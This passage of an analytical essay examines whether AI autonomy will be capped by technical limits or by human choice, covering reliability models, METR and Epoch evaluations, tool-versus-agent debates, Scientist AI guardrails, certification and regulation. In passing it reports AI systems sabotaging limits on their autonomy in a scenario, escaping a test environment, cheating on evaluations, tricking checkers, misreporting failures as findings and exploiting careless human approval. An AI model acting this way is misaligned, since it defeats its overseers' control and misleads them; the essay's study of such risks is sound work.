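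None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with very little permission. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better AI leads to more adoption, though it acknowledges that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could prevent this. It also leaves out new UK government policies so that officials can test their own, which omits one of the most obvious ways to withhold permission. Its earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) included a future called Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. The 2026 version merged it into Take-Off, where adoption scores 4. The low use in the 2025 scenario doesn't necessarily mean refusal, because people could have avoided the unpredictable models for not working well enough.

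The UK's Department of Health and Social Care gave permission even more weight when it adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. It assumed high capability and concentrated on how the health system would deploy and govern AI. Inoue simplifies in the opposite direction, dropping the upper-bound scenario and classifying nearly every conceivable situation as a singleton, a multipolar world or an ecosystem. AI that could run a hospital but only ever advises its doctors does not clearly fit any of these three categories.

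### A tree with two questions

A better tree would ask two questions about each kind of work: whether AI can do it alone, and whether people allow it to.

If AI cannot act alone and never will, the result is the upper-bound scenario. Evidence can refute this scenario but cannot fully confirm it, because a ten-year plateau could end in the eleventh year. The second question still matters here, because people may restrict an AI that isn't ready or let it act alone anyway, as Andon Labs did when it put the AI Mona in charge of a café.

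If AI can act alone but people don't allow it to, it works as an adviser or waits for approval. AI is past the upper bound, but no ecosystem forms, and people benefit from its judgement but don't get all of the savings in time and wages. Augmented Growth is a mild version of this future. In a stricter version, AI could run a hospital's pharmacy, but the law would require a pharmacist to sign for every box.

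If AI can act alone and people allow it, the ecosystem becomes possible but not certain, because premises 4 and 5 still have to hold, and agents could be common but easy to replace. Takahashi's other constraints then determine whether one agent could dominate the rest.

The answer to the second question should depend on what happens in practice. In Take-Off, people formally approve major decisions, but they almost always accept AI recommendations that they struggle to understand, so the AI is in effect allowed to act alone. A prohibition also fails if the AI can get around it, and the leading system in Take-Off secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy.

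Different kinds of work can be on different branches at the same time. The bicycle company's agent can buy inner tubes and is allowed to. It could probably buy a €4,000 batch of frames too, but the owner insists on approving that. It may not yet be able to negotiate a new lease on the workshop, even if she allowed it. A whole economy would be a similar mixture, and an ecosystem would require AI to be able and allowed to do enough of the economy's important work.

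Permission is also easier to grant than to take back. If the owner keeps her €500 limit this year, she can still remove it next year. Suppose she does, and ten years later her suppliers' agents deal only with other agents and nobody on her staff remembers how to place an order. Switching the agent off would then leave the workshop without parts. If premise 5 is right, people can easily refuse autonomy only while they can still do the work themselves.

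## Whether technical limits will cap autonomy

Takahashi argues that physics allows machines with human-level autonomy, but he leaves open whether anyone could afford to build one. If nobody can, the bicycle company owner's agent will never be able to negotiate the workshop lease, so she will never have to decide whether to let it.

### Bodies, context and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people handle everyday situations with skills they pick up by living in a body and among other people, and that nobody could write those skills down as rules. A bicycle mechanic can hear that a bearing is worn, and she knows without consulting a list that the colour of the customer's coat doesn't matter to the repair. A computer that worked from rules would need a further rule about which facts to ignore, and another about when that rule applied.

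Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his time, which consisted mostly of hand-written rules. Language models instead learn from examples and pick up a good deal of know-how that nobody wrote down. Dreyfus later extended his objection to learning systems, arguing that a network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared human needs and had something like a human body. Mona's order of eggs for a café without a stove is the kind of mistake he would have expected. But an agent can get a job done without generalising as people do. Waymo's cars, for example, predict what pedestrians will do without having anything like a human body.

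Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give a more mathematical argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They hold that engineers could build human-level intelligence only by emulating the human mind in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the mind's behaviour. The mind is a complex system, which keeps changing and reacts differently in different contexts. Records of its past behaviour are therefore not a representative sample of what it will do next, and a model fitted to them will fail when circumstances change.

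The claim that engineers must emulate the mind is weak. The purchasing agent can keep the workshop supplied with brake pads without predicting what the owner would think at every moment. The point about changing circumstances is stronger. A new import rule may be unlike anything in the agent's training data, but the agent can place an order, see that customs has stopped it, and try a domestic supplier, roughly as the owner would.

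A more general reply is Takahashi's point that a machine could copy the brain's computations. Engineers would reproduce the brain's parts and let them run, so they would not need a model that predicts the whole mind. But this shows only that one route exists, and that route could be prohibitively expensive, especially if the copy also needed years of acting in the world to become as versatile as a person.

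So the argument from principle becomes an argument about cost, which philosophy can't settle. The mistakes AI agents make, and how fast those mistakes become rarer, are better evidence of whether technical limits will cap autonomy.

### Errors that add up

At 99% reliability, the purchasing agent had a 37% chance of getting 100 orders right in a row. For a chain of 1,000 steps, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. If autonomy means long chains of steps that nobody checks, even very good agents seem bound to fail.

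Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this kind of model fitted METR's early results fairly well. He assumed that an AI has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Its chance of success is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's length in human time and h is the AI's 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, since every additional h of task length halves the chance of success. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), so the 80% horizon is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of it. An AI with a 12-hour horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of just under four hours and 99% reliable on tasks of about ten minutes.

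If the model is right, long tasks would also be extremely expensive. An agent that can retry until a checker accepts its result would need, on average, two attempts at a task as long as its horizon, 16 at a task four times as long, and about 1,000 at a task ten times as long. A human's wages for the same tasks rise only in proportion to their length. Cheaper computing would barely help, because halving the price of an attempt would extend the affordable length by only one horizon. Long autonomous work might therefore never be affordable, provided that the failure rate really is constant and developers can't reduce it much.

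METR's figures don't fit a constant rate very well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's originally published 50% and 80% horizons, which were 137 and 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 92 and 20 minutes for o3. Ord's model predicts 80% horizons of 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 30 minutes for o3, so it overestimates both models' reliability on shorter tasks. The comparison is only rough, because METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve.

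Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second parameter, k:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI models cluster around 0.6 and have hardly changed over the years, while the estimate for humans is about 0.37. With these values, an AI and a person with the same 50% horizon have the following chances of success:

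| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to METR's ratios than 0.32 is. A task ten times as long as the 50% horizon would take about 16 attempts on average instead of 1,000, though that could still be too many for most work. Estimates for very high reliability are much less certain. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and that the data can't show which curve is right.

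The most likely reason for a falling rate is that agents notice and repair some of their errors. The 37% figure holds only if any mistake ruins the task. If the agent instead repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the chance that a step does lasting damage falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. The agent can't repair every mistake, though. The purchasing agent can make up for a short delivery by ordering again, but if it pays a fraudulent supplier, the money is probably gone.

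Differences between kinds of task could also explain why success falls off slowly with length. If some kinds suit AI and others don't, the tasks that suit it will stay fairly easy even when they are long. Hamilton's curve can't separate this explanation from error repair, because it uses only the length of each task and whether the AI succeeded, not when things went wrong. Under either explanation, the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate, since a 30-minute task has 15 times as many minutes in which to fail as a 2-minute one.

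Even if Ord's original model were correct, it would not imply a ceiling on autonomy. Compounding explains why long tasks are harder than short ones, but it is no reason for the failure rate per minute to stop falling. By the model's formula, GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, failed at a rate of about 18% per minute of human time, while GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of about 40 hours, fails at about 0.03%. The rate has fallen more than 600-fold, though the comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between.

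### Work without an answer key

A better reason to expect a ceiling is that developers have made most of this progress on tasks a program can check. Newsroom America explains, in its account of METR's November 2026 update, that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, such as in choosing a new research direction. An agent that runs a business or a laboratory alone would have to make many such decisions.

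Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were still rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can presumably clear the bar without being useful to METR, whose staff have already thought of most of the obvious evaluations.

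In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), since METR (2026) lists it among the tests it gave Opus 5.5 in September. The dataset has 951 critiques of short arguments on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Human experts rated each critique on, among other things, how central its target was to the argument and how successfully it attacked that target. A model rates the same critiques and is scored on how closely it agrees with the experts, so nobody has to know whether, say, utilitarianism is true to score it.

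One of the arguments supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this critique's strength at 0 to 0.1 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated it 0.9. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which is the point of another critique.

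The test has weaknesses. One person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques. Models wrote 478 of the 951, and these were disproportionately poor, so a model might score well just by recognising the writing style. Cooper and colleagues also found that better models generally did better on the dataset, which would be unexpected if philosophical judgement were entirely beyond AI.

METR noticed similar lapses in research. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In March, METR also found that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

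Epoch AI tests AI systems on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round. Epoch grades each piece of work against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means it could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Every piece of work they produced would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it.

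In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In another task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

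In Hong's November test of six models, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, still short of the employee standard. If the two rounds of testing are comparable, the best score rose 17 points within a month. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But the models tended to stop after their first attempt and to choose their own output over better human work.

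That preference matters for the argument about errors because an agent repairs a mistake only if it recognises the mistake. GPT-6 Astra treated its own mistake as a discovery, so more steps would not have helped.

Epoch's averages also leave out some successes. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, its average could stay below 100% forever while AI takes over more of the work.

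OpenAI's own figures are just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Programs can check much of that coding, so judgement can't be the only thing agents lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that people at the company still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

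Results in research mathematics strongly suggest that AI has some judgement of its own. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Anthropic reported that in the same month an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem. The algorithm is faster than many researchers had believed possible. Work like this requires many choices about which approaches to pursue or drop, with little feedback until the proof is nearly complete.

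But people chose the problems, and because proofs can be checked, OpenAI could discard thousands of failed attempts and keep the successes. If an agent signed eleven leases for the bicycle company, the owner couldn't simply discard the ten bad ones. The mathematics therefore shows that AI can exercise judgement over long stretches of work towards a clear goal, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can choose the goal or recognise success when nobody has defined it.

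### Shortages of data, computing power and experience

AI might also stop improving because developers run out of a resource they need, such as training data. The "Plateau" scenario in *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes such a future. Developers use up the high-quality text on the internet, and artificial data prove costly and ineffective. They turn to training agents against automatic checkers, but every field needs its own checker, and the agents learn to trick the checkers instead of mastering the work. Agents still lose track of long tasks. Investors lose patience, and progress nearly stops by late 2026.

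Late 2026 has turned out differently from what CFG predicted. METR's time horizons were still doubling every few months, and Anthropic had just gone public in what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster listing. CFG was right about cheating, which GPT-5.6 Sol did at a record rate on METR's tasks, but it has not stopped progress.

AI progress has sped up, at least on tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, all of which are based heavily on programming and mathematics. The acceleration coincided with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning puzzles in which a model gets only five attempts and no external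 tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it.

A shortage of computing power could still slow AI progress. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's recent progress, roughly twice as fast as before, rules out the strongest claims about this bottleneck, because extra research labour from AI evidently helped without a matching increase in computing power. He still considers a later bottleneck plausible, partly because some new methods may work only at ever larger scales.

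Cost is a more immediate limit. Udinmwen reports that top AI researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day. An AI company may find that worthwhile if the agents speed up a valuable model, but a bicycle company would not pay that much for any job in the workshop. Ordering brake pads, however, needs so little computing that the cost hardly matters. Takahashi's premise that people can build autonomy at a realistic cost could therefore hold for some work long before it holds for the rest.

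The inability to learn on the job may be harder to fix. A language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed once its developer releases it. A human buyer learns over a year that one supplier always ships short and that the mechanics hate a certain brand of chain. The AI purchasing agent can write such facts in a file and read them before each order. It is less clear whether it can gain a skill or a sense of taste from notes, and the cluttered chart that Fable 5.1 made after seeing many good ones suggests that examples aren't always enough. Developers can retrain a model on records of its work, but doing this separately for each small company would be expensive.

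### Permanent, temporary and local ceilings

If technical limits permanently capped autonomy, time horizons would level off for many years, even on checkable tasks, while spending kept rising and researchers tried new methods and new kinds of AI. Systems with very different designs would get stuck on the same tasks, which would suggest that the obstacle is the tasks themselves rather than one technology. Nothing measured up to December 2026 fits this pattern. METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but still found it substantially better than its predecessor on verifiable tasks.

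If the ceiling were temporary, progress would slow when a particular input ran short and pick up again once developers found more of it or learned to do without it. CFG's scenario illustrates how hard it is to tell a temporary ceiling from a lasting one in advance. Its two endings diverge only when a leading company finishes one last training run, which uses a new method and five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the agent is only slightly more reliable, and AI ends up as a useful tool. In the other, the agent works consistently over much longer tasks, and a rival matches it four months later.

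With a local ceiling, AI would keep improving at some kinds of work and stay stuck at others. The evidence from 2026 fits this best, though AI is also making progress in the areas where it seemed stuck. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. But ratings for evaluation design rose within a year, and the best scores on Epoch's tasks rose within a month. Tracking the same judgement tasks for several years, with the same people grading them, would be a useful test. If agents can complete month-long programming projects by then but METR's staff still can't use any evaluation the agents design, judgement is a real barrier rather than a skill that AI acquires later.

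Such a barrier would still allow a great deal of autonomy. An agent could handle the bicycle company's purchasing for years, deal with the suppliers' agents and correct most of its own mistakes, while the owner alone decided whether to open a second shop.

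## Whether people can cap autonomy by choice

The owner of the bicycle company still approves every order of €500 or more, although her purchasing agent could probably place most of them alone. Takahashi expects limits like hers to disappear, because a machine is more useful the longer it can act without direction. The opposing view is older than today's language models. Its supporters want tool AI, which answers or assists on request and doesn't act on its own to pursue goals.

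### Tools against agents

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticised a charity that hoped to make future AI safe by giving it the right goals. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that a powerful AI needed goals at all. He wrote that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best serve some aim, given the data they have. A tool then presents the answer, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it scores several routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, so he expected that they could also build very advanced AI that does only the calculation and presents the result.

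He also saw no reason for a tool to mislead its user, since neither step directs it to bring anything about. That is convincing for a route planner, but a language model's behaviour comes from training, with no separate line of code that scores plans, so it is harder to be sure that it only presents its best answer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

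*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016), the best-known reply to Karnofsky, argues that agents will beat tools commercially and will also be more intelligent.

The commercial argument begins with the delay that human checks cause. If checks take up a share s of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/s times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can therefore become at most twice as fast. This limit matters a great deal in trading and in war, but much less in a bicycle workshop. If the owner takes three minutes to approve a large order and delivery takes three days, the approval accounts for less than 0.1% of the wait. Removing it would save her about 90 minutes a month over 30 such orders.

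Gwern also expects human checkers to stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, decided more and more games. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. In Epoch AI's tests in autumn 2026, even the best models produced work below the standard for employees, so a competent checker still had plenty to add. That is a reason to keep people involved for now, but it weakens as AI improves, so it doesn't show that they always will be.

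Gwern's last commercial point is that people want results more than advice, as a traveller wants to reach her destination more than she wants good directions to it. That is true, but she also wants to arrive unhurt, and her insurer cares about this too. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but insists that there will always be pressure to adopt them. This concession allows for a future that Takahashi's tree omits, in which AI could act alone but people do not let it.

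The argument about intelligence starts with a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do whatever a tool can do. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. But the proof compares only what the two can achieve and leaves out the damage they can do. The same reasoning would imply that a purchasing agent with full access to the company's bank account is never worse than one without it, because the reasoning ignores the money the agent could lose.

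A better reason is that an AI learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a manufacturer wants to find the load at which a type of spoke breaks, to within 1% of the possible range. With randomly chosen loads, it would need to test roughly 100 spokes. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs only seven, because seven halvings leave less than 1%. Gwern cites theoretical results with this pattern and lists dozens of cases in which AI improved by making such choices, such as which parts of an image to examine closely.

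Most of these choices, however, happen inside the computer and don't require anyone to let the AI act in the world. Software can also propose the next load and leave a technician to run the test. Karnofsky suggested something similar in 2012, that a tool could recommend which data to collect and people could drop particular steps of the review once they had seen them work.

Gwern's most persuasive example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself. The rapid progress of reasoning models since 2024 is further evidence, since developers train them largely by rewarding successful attempts. So Gwern seems to be right that acting makes AI more intelligent. But AlphaGo acted in a simulated game. A developer can train a model by letting it act in simulations and then sell a product that only gives advice, although such training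 may leave the model with goals that nobody intended.

### What the current proposals cap

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wants to build AI without goals from the start. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and the pursuit of goals, and argue that people would lose control only of an AI that had all three. Their Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate probabilities. If asked whether a supplier would deliver by Thursday, it might answer 70% and list the explanations behind the estimate.

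*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training would achieve this. If a supplier's website promises next-day delivery, the training data record only that the supplier made the promise. The AI has to estimate whether the promise is true, so it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. The training also uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the AI for what happens after someone acts on a prediction, so it gives the AI no incentive to steer events.

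They also derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective about equally well, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which random variation would almost never produce. The reasoning is sensible, but nobody has measured R or C for a real system. Bengio and colleagues also list requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but they don't give an algorithm for it.

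Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the predictor would compare the odds of harm if the agent went ahead with the odds if it did nothing, and would block the action if the logarithm of their ratio exceeded a threshold. If a large order raised the chance of a serious loss from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would rise about tenfold and the logarithm would be about 2.3. The measure is relative, so raising a risk from one in a billion to one in 100 million would give about the same score, and whoever set the threshold would have to allow for that. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for an agent that wants to install a software patch, which adds independent checks to the predictor's forecast.

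Scientist AI is still in development. In July 2026, Bengio's nonprofit LawZero received computing resources from Nvidia to train and test Scientist AI's core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would instead cap a combination of properties. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow a Waymo car, which is autonomous but does only one kind of work, and a chatbot that waits for questions, which is general but not very autonomous. To keep developers from combining all three properties, he proposes strict liability for such systems and limits on computing power of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ per second for running it.

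Computing power is only a rough proxy for the three properties, since a model's autonomy can change while its computing power stays the same. But outsiders can count chips much more easily than they can check whether a company's staff really approve what its agents do.

Aguirre also contributed to the Foresight Institute's Tool AI Pathway, a scenario report by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. It explores a future in which powerful but controllable systems with limited agency deliver many of the benefits that people expect from more autonomous AI. Petrini and Erkers describe what could happen under certain conditions, so the scenario helps make such a future concrete but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

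*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argues against developing software that writes and runs its own code beyond constraints set in advance. With less autonomous agents, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent could create security holes that nobody foresaw. The paper cites a false alarm in which US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, an error people discovered by comparing different warning systems.

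They say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy, which is hard to accept without qualification. By their own analysis, agents can become more helpful and efficient as their autonomy increases, and they don't explain why these gains should stop short of full autonomy. Coding agents are useful largely because they write code, run it and fix what fails. But most of that work can be done in a restricted environment, which their limit would still allow.

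Adewumi and colleagues want a permanent ban on "fully autonomous" AI, a term they use only for AI that sets its own goals without responsible oversight. They reject lifting the ban after some period because they think several of their arguments will always apply.

These proposals would have very different effects on the bicycle company.

| Proposal | What it caps | Could an AI place the company's orders alone? |
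|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Carrying out actions | No, it could only recommend them |
| Scientist AI | Goals, and any action except estimating probabilities | No, but it could check another agent's orders |
| Aguirre | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Yes, if it was narrow or limited enough |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Running its own code beyond set constraints | Yes, with a fixed set of tools |
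| Adewumi and colleagues | Choosing its own goals without oversight | Yes, if the owner set its goals and oversaw it |

The last three caps would not rule out Takahashi's ecosystem scenario, since large numbers of limited agents could still form one.

### Certificates, laws and company rules

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company independent of the developer would issue them. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. Other agents could read the certificate, so a supplier's software could refuse orders from uncertified buyers.

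A certificate would lapse after a change to the agent's environment or technical specification, which includes its model, prompts and tools. If the bicycle company gave its agent a tool for editing the supplier database, the developer would have to apply again, although the issuer could handle minor updates quickly. Developers change models and prompts so often that issuers might spend most of their time on renewals. It is also difficult to prove that an agent will never exceed a given level of autonomy, because tests can cover only some of the situations the agent will meet.

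Companies can set caps for themselves. At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues use five levels of allowed autonomy, from A1, where a person starts every task, to A5, where the agent runs operations within policies that people set in advance. The agent's abilities determine the highest level it could have, and reviewers choose a lower one if the risk at that level is unacceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. This is some evidence against Takahashi's premise, because a profit-seeking company has decided that more autonomy often isn't worth the risk. But ExxonMobil would bear much of the cost of a ruined well, and companies may be less careful when the damage would be to someone else.

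The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", meaning that it can operate with some independence from people. The Act sets no general limit on autonomy. For high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Most high-risk uses don't require a person to approve each decision, but some forms of biometric identification require two people to confirm a match. Ordering brake pads isn't a high-risk use, so the owner would have these duties only if she used the agent for something like choosing which mechanic to hire.

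Even a legally binding cap on autonomy can be postponed before it takes effect. The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the models must accept shutdown and must fail a task if they can complete it only by working around the rules. For example, an agent with a limit of €500 per order would have to leave €4,000 worth of frames unordered rather than split the purchase into nine smaller orders. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in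 training and plans to use a revised version from 2027. It can also relax the rules, since it wrote them itself.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot's rules in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

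The physician is in the loop for the first 100 patients. During the next 400, she can no longer prevent a mistake, but she can contact the patient afterward and change the treatment. That is often good enough for a cream that takes weeks to work. After the 500th patient, she is out of the loop for everyone outside the sample.

These numbers of patients are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. An AI that made a serious mistake with 3% of its patients would have about a 5% chance of getting through the first 100 without one. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, we could rule out only error rates above about 0.6%, by the same 5% standard. A problem that affected one patient in 1,000, such as a dangerous reaction with an unusual medicine, would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

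The weekly sample is best at catching repeated mistakes. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 of them. A single mistake has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. If the AI makes the same mistake in ten prescriptions a week, the sample has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them, so the physician would probably notice the problem within a few weeks.

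This arrangement seems sensible for acne creams, mainly because the short list limits the damage from mistakes that the reviews miss. It would be much riskier for drugs where a single wrong dose can kill. The approvals were always going to end, so in the long run the list is the real cap on autonomy. Nolla would earn more with a longer list, and a good record with creams could become an argument for adding pills, even though it would be weak evidence about them.

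### The pressure to remove a cap

Competition can make a cap expensive even for someone who wants to keep it. Suppose approving large orders costs the owner €150 a month in time. Without her approval, the agent would make a bad order about once in 50 months, at a cost of €5,000, or €100 a month on average. She would save €50 a month by dropping the approvals, and a rival who had already dropped them could undercut her. But if a bad order of brake pads also did €5,000 worth of harm to customers, and the law made her pay for it, the expected loss would rise to €200 a month and keeping the approvals would be cheaper. Liability can therefore change what is profitable, which Takahashi's premise treats as fixed. Liability works less well for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

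Voluntary restraint has a mixed record. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues reported that technology companies were holding back agents that made purchases by themselves, for fear that one might drain a bank account. By 2026, Amazon's marketplace let companies' agents buy software within a budget. Gwern describes a similar change in the US military, which had insisted that a human would always make the decision in drone warfare. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

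States are harder to restrain than companies, because no court can reliably make a government pay for the harm it causes. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent to win a race would also ignore advice on how to give it safe goals, so the right response was security measures to stop such people. This is a good argument against relying on safe goals alone, but it leaves open who would stop a major power. Bengio and colleagues accept that no technical solution is enough and call for regulation and international treaties. A treaty on autonomy would be hard to verify, because a government could remove the human approvals from a weapons system in an afternoon without moving any hardware. That is a strong reason to also limit something visible, such as large computing centres.

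A cap that relies on approval works poorly when people approve without reading, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment seemed to. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this and gradually get her to approve riskier actions. The usual remedy is to ask less often and about more important actions. The owner might read three requests a month carefully, even if she wouldn't read 30. She could also have someone occasionally plant an absurd order, such as one for 900 bells, to check whether she is still paying attention.

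An AI could do the checking instead, as Scientist AI would. It wouldn't get bored, but the owner would depend on it to notice what she can't. Bengio and colleagues say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so someone would have to keep improving it as agents improved.

A cap on tools must also account for short programs that can turn a tool into an agent. Such a program asks the tool what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result back, and repeats. In the code Mitchell and colleagues use to illustrate levels of autonomy, about two lines separate a program that prints a model's answer from one that lets the model decide whether to continue. The tool may even recommend the change. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, observes that the AI itself is one of the most useful resources its user has, so the best plan it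 can find may be to put the AI to work. If the owner asked for the cheapest way to keep the workshop stocked, a good tool might suggest that she let it place the orders.

Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way. They propose having another copy of the predictor assess each question and answer and block those with too high a risk of harm. That could work while a company runs the model on its own computers, but anyone with a downloadable copy could leave out the check. Even then, removing the AI's own goals would be useful, because the resulting agent would pursue its user's goal without hidden aims. People would have to worry about misuse, but less about the AI turning against its user.

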